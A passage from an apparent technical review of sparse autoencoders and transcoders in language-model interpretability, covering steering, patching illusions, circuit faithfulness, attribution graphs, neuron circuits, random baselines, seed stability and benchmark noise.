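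Few latents had a single consistent direction. Among those an automated search selected for editing which country a city belongs to, 5 of 7,715 ReLU latents had one, as did 14 of 1,167 TopK latents and 6 of 1,750 Matryoshka latents. Another 14–36%, depending on the design, showed some low-dimensional pattern. The researchers also examined 239 latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule stated in the prompt. They could classify the pattern for only 80, of which 74 were scattered.

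These counts depend on thresholds that the researchers set, and they don't show that the scattered latents are meaningless. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Its effects would scatter across the vocabulary even if it did the same job each time. Testing such a latent requires comparing what its description predicts for each prompt with the logit changes on that prompt. Averaging the changes over prompts would hide the effect.

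### Latents that detect and latents that steer

A description based on when a latent is active may be little help in predicting what happens when someone increases its activation. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that how well a latent steers depends on its type. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* summarises their distinction as one between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which affect its output in ways people can understand. For instance, a latent that responds to the token after a punctuation mark might detect that position reliably and still have no obvious effect on what the model writes.

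Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested how closely the two properties go together. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For interpretability, they used SAEBench's automated score for descriptions. For steering, they used the procedure from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. A judge rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

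score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method cannot score well by filling the text with the concept until the text stops making sense.

SAEs with more interpretable latents were somewhat better at steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, ignoring ties, the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and was indistinguishable from zero at an L0 of 520 or more. Wang and colleagues compared average scores for whole SAEs, so these correlations do not show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are better for steering.

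They then amplified each latent, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and selected latents by the size of that change. These latents steered 53% better on average than latents chosen by a score from Arad and colleagues. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Some of that fall may be a side effect of the selection, since keeping only latents that steer strongly leaves less variation in steering to explain. Even so, a latent's interpretability is a poor guide to how well it will steer.

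SAE steering has also compared badly with simpler methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* notes that simpler baselines often outperformed SAE latents in AxBench. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a large gap on CLaS-Bench, a newer test where Llama 3.1 8B is steered to answer in a chosen language. The baseline, called difference in means, subtracts the average activation on one group of texts from the average on another and steers with the result. It scored 84.5 when computed from the model's activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. The two versions used different layers at their selected settings, so part of the gap may not be due to the SAE.

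These results matter most for controlling a model. They are weaker evidence about whether latents are features, because a difference in means, like a dense probe, can combine many features at once.

A failure to steer is stronger evidence against a label when the label implies that the latent helps produce a behaviour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that candidate reasoning latents often tracked simpler patterns that accompany reasoning in text. In a small steering experiment, changing such latents barely affected benchmark results, whereas one would expect a larger effect if they controlled reasoning.

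### Edits outside the model's normal range

Even when an edit keeps the reconstruction error, the edited activation may be unlike any that real text would produce, because latents with ordinary individual values can form an unnatural combination. This could happen if someone sets the Arabic-script latent to its usual value while the model processes an English sentence about tax law.

Large steering values make this worse. Suppose a later neuron activates only when a latent exceeds 6, and the latent never exceeds 5 on real text. Steering the latent to 25 would activate the neuron and might change the output dramatically, an effect the latent never has on real text.

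To measure how the response changes with dose, Guo and colleagues added between one and five times each latent's highest observed activation and compared the results with the gradient's prediction. Among the latents they had selected with the statistical measure, the prediction was off by more than half of its own size for 4–24% at the lowest dose and 65–74% at the highest. The share of runs in which the model's top answer token changed rose from 5–22% to 30–68%.

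A behaviour that appears only at the highest dose is weak evidence about what the latent does at natural values. Reporting the whole dose-response curve, beginning with doses in the latent's observed range, is more informative. Patching also helps, because the replacement value comes from a real prompt.

But patching can change the answer by a route that the model did not use before, a problem that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2023. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the patched direction can combine one part that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along the combined direction transfers the concept's signal from the first part to the second, which then changes the answer.

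For example, let c be 1 or −1 depending on the concept, let the activation h be (c, 0, c), and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. On natural inputs the output equals c, which comes entirely from the third coordinate, because the first coordinate has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

Patching the component along (1, 1, 0) from an input with c = 1 into an input with c = −1 adds (1, 1, 0) to the activation, giving (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 1, so the patch is a complete success by the usual standard, but it does not change the coordinate that the network actually uses. Ablation is no more reliable in this case. Removing the component along (1, 1, 0) from an input with c = 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0.

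Testing the two parts separately exposes the problem, because only their combination changes the output. Patching the first coordinate alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the second alone has none because it is zero on both inputs. This check still depends on the choice of prompts. If the second coordinate represented the concept in French text, the route would be a real one that the English prompts didn't reveal.

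SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion than directions found by searching for an effect on the output. SAE training rewards reconstruction of natural activations, and a direction with a component along a coordinate that is always zero in those activations adds error unless other latents cancel it. The illusion is still possible, because learned directions are only approximate and the output may be very sensitive to a small dormant component.

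## Interventions on groups of features and circuits

Ablating latents one at a time can miss redundant latents or count the same effect twice. Suppose latents A and B both have the value 1 and the output is ReLU(A + B − 1). Ablating either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. The separate effects add up to 2, but ablating both lowers the output by only 1.

Such interactions matter in practice because dictionaries often spread one concept over several latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A latent for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but no latent was. Many latents seemed to promote the word, each only in some contexts. An experiment on the concept therefore has to change a group of latents, and the experimenter has to decide which latents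 to include.

### Comparing an SAE with a supervised dictionary

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, judged groups of latents against a dictionary they built from labels. Their main task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, the parallel units within attention layers that move information between tokens. It also suggested which attributes of a prompt matter: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first.

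The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for Mary as the indirect object is the average activation over prompts where she is the indirect object, minus the average ā over all prompts. The dictionary's reconstruction of an activation a is then

â = ā + u(object is Mary) + u(repeated name is John) + u(Mary comes first)

This dictionary shows how well a set of directions can do on the task, so it serves as a benchmark for an SAE's score. Makelov and colleagues compared the dictionary with SAEs in three tests.

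The first test is approximation. Let m(·) be the average gap between the logits of the two names when the activations of a group of heads take the value in brackets. Without any edit, this gap is about 3.3. The reconstruction should be sufficient for the task, and removing it should do as much damage as replacing the activation with the average:

sufficiency = m(â) / m(a)

necessity = 1 − |m(ā) − m(ā + a − â)| / |m(ā) − m(a)|

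The term a − â is the reconstruction error. Suppose replacing the activation with its average lowers the gap from 3.3 to 0.3, and adding the error to that average raises it to 0.9. The error then restores 0.6 of the 3.0 that was lost, or a fifth of what the heads contribute, so the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

SAEs of the standard design (a ReLU with a penalty on total activity) did well on both scores when trained on prompts from the task, but not when trained on general web text, as the SAEs most people use are.

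The second test, sparse control, checks whether changing a few latents can change one attribute. To turn Mary into another name, a greedy algorithm subtracts latents active on the original prompt and adds latents active on a prompt with the new name, choosing those that bring the two activations closest together. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does when the experimenter patches in the whole activation from the second prompt. The algorithm doesn't use interpretations of the latents, so an SAE can pass even if its latents divide up the information differently than the three attributes do.

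An edit that changes few latents can still be large. An SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of two names and their order, so that each prompt activates only one. Swapping that latent would always work, but it would overwrite both names and their order at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction came from the removed latents.

The third test is whether the latents' descriptions match their causal roles. The algorithm has to pick latents by description, starting with those whose activity best matches "the object is Mary" by F1 score. If the descriptions are right, editing these latents should also change the name.

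With two latents per edit, the standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Both did best when the algorithm could ignore descriptions. An earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries, so the conclusion depended strongly on the SAE design.

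The setup favored the successful SAEs, however. They were trained on data from the task itself, and the TopK version had exactly three active latents, one for each attribute. In another experiment, on a small model trained on children's stories, Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on the same general data as the model. Changing as many as eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised directions. On a third task, where GPT-2 small completes a range of years such as "from the year 1713 to the year 17", swapping two latents gave the same prediction as a full patch 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit. These SAEs were also task-specific.

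Even task-specific SAEs missed variables that the model used. One attention head's query, the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to, contains both names, and ablating either name changes the logit gap by about 0.5. The best SAE had latents that matched 85% of the indirect objects but only 10% of the repeated names (a match is an F1 of at least 0.5). The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. An SAE can therefore miss a variable because its directions are slightly shorter than another variable's, even if both affect the output about as much. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

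### Changing one fact about a city

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests a similar kind of control on factual knowledge. If patching some latents from a prompt about Tokyo makes the model answer that Paris is in Japan, the model should still answer that people there speak French and that the city is in Europe. The overall score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. Patching the whole activation changes every attribute, so the two rates are 100% and 0%. With no patching, they are 0% and 100%. Both cases average 50%, so 50% is the baseline.

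Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether four early public SAEs for GPT-2 small could separate a city's country from its continent. The SAEs struggled to do as well as the individual coordinates of the activation, and none came close to directions found by a supervised search.

A good dictionary can still get a low score. Makelov and colleagues object that the attributes in such tests make sense to people but may not match the variables in the model's computation. For example, if the model works out the continent from the country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. A perfect dictionary would then fail a test that expects the continent to stay the same. Indirect object identification is less exposed to this problem, because independent experiments had already identified the attributes that the heads use.

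### Measuring a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of nodes and connections proposed to account for a behaviour. In the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, the nodes are SAE latents from many places in the network. The method starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's preference for "are" over "is". It does this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the latent's values on the two prompts. The latents with the largest contributions form the circuit. The SAEs' reconstruction errors can also be nodes, so a circuit may depend on information that no latent represents.

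Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the two usual measures of such a circuit. Let m(M) be the whole model's average score, for instance the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. Let m(C) be the score when every node outside the circuit takes its average value, m(C̄) the score when every node inside it does, and m(∅) the score when all nodes do. Then

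faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower value means a more complete circuit.

Suppose the whole model scores 5, and ablating every node lowers this to 1. The circuit alone scores 4.6, so its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. But when we ablate the circuit and keep the rest, the model still scores 4, so the completeness is 3/4, or 0.75. The circuit can produce nearly all of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can produce most of it without the circuit, which we would miss if we measured only faithfulness.

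Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out a node that works against the correct answer, the circuit alone might score 5.8, for a faithfulness of 1.2. An average near 1 can therefore hide omitted nodes whose effects cancel out. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores also change a great deal with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

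### Attribution graphs

SAE latents are awkward units for tracing a computation. Between the latents of one layer and those of the next lies a nonlinear feed-forward layer, so one latent's effect on another depends on everything else that enters that layer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this by using transcoders, which replace the layer's computation. Theirs was a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

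ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

where a(k) holds the values of the latents that read from layer k, W(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the feed-forward output there.

Substituting these outputs for all the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million latents chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial predictions, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, the replacement is not a safe substitute when it disagrees with the original on half of the less obvious tokens.

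To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add the error back at every layer and token, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The local model's output then matches the original exactly. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the latents are good.

With those values fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A source latent s with value a(s) contributes a(s) · w(s→t) to a target latent t, where w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the linear paths between them. An attribution graph shows these contributions. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

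The graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's implications by changing latents in the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the final digits and another for the approximate size of the sum. They reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6. The final-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would give a final digit of 8. By the same logic, reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the division into two paths more strongly than it supports any exact account of how the model computes the final digit.

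They also compared the graphs with ablations more broadly. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second latent when the first was ablated. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions.

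These checks are fairly easy to pass. The team usually changed groups of latents they had assembled by hand, and they often chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, which excludes any effect a latent has by redirecting attention. Ameisen and colleagues call the validation very coarse, since a graph implies a specific effect for every latent at every layer and they tested mostly the directions of group effects.

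The method also fails on many prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies are therefore selected successes. In one failed case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

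### When a replacement computes the answer differently

A transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's, a problem called mechanistic unfaithfulness. SAEs are less prone to this because they only describe what an activation contains, while a transcoder also describes how one activation leads to the next.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that Olah calls very preliminary, describes a simple case in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original network lacks. The network outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate separately, using two neurons per coordinate, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on ordinary random data found these neurons. When Olah made 5% of the training data copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder learned a latent that was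 active specifically on p and produced the whole output for p. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it needs one active latent for p instead of three.

A small change to the input shows the difference. Suppose the memorising latent has activation z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds z to each of the first three outputs, and no other latent is active near p. At p, z is 1 and the first three outputs are correctly (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original network outputs (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). As with the networks that agreed whenever h₁ = h₂, the transcoder can match the original network perfectly on the training data and still respond differently to an intervention.

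Olah's tentative remedy is to train on the responses too. The Jacobian J of a layer is the matrix of slopes that records how much each output changes with each input. In the example, the original's Jacobian at p has a 1 for each input's effect on its own output and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has a 1 for the effect of each of the first three inputs on all three outputs. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

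‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute, so Olah compared their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average. The memorising latent disappeared, although the directions of a few other latents remained slightly inaccurate.

It is unclear how well this would work in a language model. A transcoder might reduce the penalty by using latents that have large weights but are barely active, which would change the slopes and almost nothing else. Superposition is another difficulty, because some of the original's slopes are interference between features that share neurons. Olah doesn't think a transcoder should copy those slopes, so a perfect match is not the goal.

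Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's computation, because their latents can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions by known steps. The transcoder represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, and its outputs still matched the model's.

For example, suppose a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas by first retrieving "Texas" and then using it to retrieve "Austin". A cross-layer latent that is active on "Dallas" could write "Texas" at an early layer and "Austin" at a later one. The transcoder would then reproduce every layer's output correctly with fewer active latents. But the graph would show no connection from "Texas" to "Austin", so a reader would wrongly predict that replacing "Texas" with "California" leaves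 the answer unchanged. In the original model, that edit would change the answer to "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this in their graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a transcoder with separate latents for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer version combined them into latents at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer. Intervening on the intermediate step in the original model is the most direct way to find out.

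### Circuits made of neurons

Learned dictionaries introduce reconstruction errors and the risk of unfaithful shortcuts, problems that the network's own neurons do not have. Researchers used dictionaries anyway, partly because they believed that a circuit of neurons would be far too large. Arora and colleagues tested that belief on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using a benchmark from Marks and colleagues with four sentence templates. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select nodes and 40 other pairs to measure faithfulness and completeness.

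Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from the choice of baseline. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, after the layer's last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, which made the baseline circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits.

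A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron as constants when it computes gradients, and needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The approximation only affects which neurons the method selects, because the final tests ablate nodes in the original model. Neurons also remained competitive with SAE latents on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

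They then traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers the question about Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

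The Dallas result is weaker than the agreement result because Arora and colleagues selected neurons by hand. They chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and manually excluded 12 others from their circuits. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The agreement result is narrow, though, because it comes from simple sentences built on four templates.

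Ameisen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about neurons. Their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on automated measures of interpretability and on measures of how much of a graph's influence came from errors. But they had discarded every neuron below an activation threshold and, as Arora and colleagues point out, did not report results from running the same tracing method on all the neurons. The two comparisons also measure different things. A circuit of 200 neurons shows that few neurons matter for the task, but each of them may still have several meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue and Korean text can have a single clear role in sentences about parents and secretaries.

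A small, faithful circuit therefore no longer by itself justifies training a dictionary. Training one now makes sense only if its latents have cleaner descriptions over ordinary text than neurons do, or better predict the effects of interventions, by enough to outweigh the reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues accordingly want every new dictionary method to be compared with neurons.

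## Comparisons with random dictionaries, untrained networks and repeated runs

Comparing a dictionary with neurons shows whether the dictionary was worth training, but not whether its latents are features. A score supports the claim that they are only if something known to contain no learned features scores worse. Suppose 90% of the latents that match features pass a test. If 10% of random latents also pass, passing multiplies the odds that a latent matches a feature by 9. If 87% of random latents pass, it multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so passing is almost no evidence that a latent matches a feature.

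### Dictionaries with a random half

Korznikov and colleagues randomised either the encoder or the decoder of an SAE and trained the other half as usual, on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps the random projections that determine when latents are active, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained. A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

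The paper's abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. They score 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL. But the three baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active per token.

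| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close on probing but is much worse at editing, and the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Even the frozen decoder in this table contains some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations.

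Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. With only three runs per condition, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

Editing with trained SAEs barely worked on the other two layers they studied. The SAEs scored about 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, while an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5. We can therefore learn little from a baseline matching a trained SAE on these layers.

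### How a random direction can pass

Scores for descriptions and probes depend on when a latent is active, not on its decoder direction. If the encoder learns to activate a latent on French text, "French" accurately describes the latent's activity even if its direction is random. Freezing the decoder therefore doesn't remove learned features from these tests, because the encoder is still trained.

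Selection also raises probing scores, because the researcher picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept and some will correlate with it by chance. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random projections would typically have a correlation of about 0.09 with any given direction. If nearly all the variation were in 50 dimensions, the correlation would be about 0.55. Editing on RAVEL also involves selection, because a trained mask determines which latents to patch, and a combination of many random directions can approximate a useful one.

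The baselines do worst on the tests that depend most on the half that was left random. With the frozen decoder, most of the trained SAE's advantage over an edit that does nothing disappears. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the average score for the trained SAE was 0.90. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a score based on a latent's activity does not validate its direction, but weaker evidence that all the standard tests fail to detect learning.

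The soft-frozen decoder's editing score seems to contradict this, since it equals the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder can hardly align with features beyond chance. But this calculation counts only close matches. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature's direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

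d = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, yet its cosine with f is 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a lot about a feature, and patching it moves the activation substantially along f.

The paper's test of stricter limits fits this explanation. A minimum cosine of 0.9 leaves room for a learned component of 0.44, and a minimum of 0.95 leaves room for 0.31. The editing score was 0.73 at the original limit, 0.71 at 0.9, 0.68 at 0.95, and 0.56 for a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but the largest drop comes when training can't change the directions at all. The result shows that latents with inaccurate directions can still score well on RAVEL, so a good score does not establish that a latent's direction is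 right.

No reply to the paper seems to have been published as of October 2026. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, and they recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. This advice is useful as long as researchers interpret each baseline's score separately.

### Networks that never learned anything

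Another comparison trains the SAE in the same way but on a randomised network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with open Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained matrices for embedding tokens and computing logits and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the weights saved before training began. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

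For the largest model, fuzzing scores for latents from trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction were also often similar for trained and random networks. The scores separated the two better in small models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer transformer. Loss recovered isn't a useful comparison here because a random network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

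The measure that did separate them was the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In the random networks it stayed low. High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, however, because the control had high entropy at every layer.

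A random transformer still gives each token a distinctive vector, so a latent that detects the word "Paris" there can have an accurate description without reflecting anything learned in training. The comparison therefore undermines the inference that a network learned a concept because one of its latents has a clear description. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs do find more there.

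Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks have such interpretable latents. The first is that the text already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse code. The second is that random layers make their inputs sparser. When they passed data through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the output with a sparser code than they needed for the input, even when the input was Gaussian noise with no sparse structure. They found evidence for both explanations in toy models and left open which matters more in transformers.

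The failure to separate trained networks from random ones may be specific to language. In chess experiments, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more of the board state from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results differ because concepts in text tend to be rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare or visible in a single move.

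### Do repeated runs find the same latents?

If a dictionary reflects the network's features, training it again with only the random seed changed should produce much the same latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. If two runs disagree, at least one of them has not fully recovered the true features.

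Most studies match latents by the cosine between their directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict version that pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. A latent counts as shared only if both pairings agree and both cosines exceed 0.7.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that agreement between runs was often poor; Chanin gives their figure as about 30% of latents shared. Larger dictionaries and a larger k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Earlier studies found more than 90% of latents shared on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older SAE design that also gave more overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that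 often fewer than half the latents persist across runs, and that frequent latents with clear meanings tend to be more stable than rare ones.

Two dictionaries can have low overlap even if every latent in both is a real feature. If a network has 100,000 features and each dictionary learns a random 30,000 of them, the two will share about 30% of their latents. Real dictionaries aren't random samples, because training favours common features, but that bias would also explain why the common latents are the stable ones.

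Two runs may also describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. Let F and G be two features at right angles. One run might learn F and G, and another might learn the diagonals (F + G)/√2 and (F − G)/√2. Both pairs span the same plane, so if the data don't favor either pair, the seed determines which latents a run learns within that plane. A cosine threshold of 0.7 can miss this disagreement, since each diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with F.

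*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports this second account for many unstable latents. In a comparison across models, layers and SAE designs, the unstable latents were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that recurred between runs. Individually, they contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, for which the stable latents carried most of the relevant information. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Claims about a single unstable latent are therefore risky, though claims about the subspace around it may still hold.

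Some findings might hold even if the latents change. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from SAEs trained with different seeds. Its measure of where causal influence is concentrated was stable across retrained physics networks, but this does not directly show that the measure would be stable across retrained SAEs.

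Constraining training can increase agreement between runs, but the increase is hard to interpret. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to be 1, and obtains more similar dictionaries from different seeds on Gemma 2 2B. But a constraint can also make two runs produce the same errors. For example, two decoders frozen at the same random initialization would agree perfectly without having learned any directions.

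### How reliable the benchmark scores are

A comparison with a baseline also requires a test precise enough to detect a difference. Chanin checked the precision of six SAEBench measures by running each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how far apart scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be statistically reliable.

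| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of probing. They found a gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder, which is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin estimates is needed for single evaluations. The test may therefore be too noisy to detect a real advantage.

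Chanin then tested whether the measures could distinguish SAEs that differed in one setting. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from the variation between seeds and between stages of training. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, and the other three were the overall RAVEL score and two versions of probing on 113 datasets. On several other measures, the highest-scoring variant was different for each of the three seeds. A researcher who trains each design once and picks the highest score may therefore be choosing a design that scored well because of its seed.

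He recommends abandoning two measures, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then ablates the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the others'. Some flawed synthetic SAEs scored higher than a perfect one on SCR.

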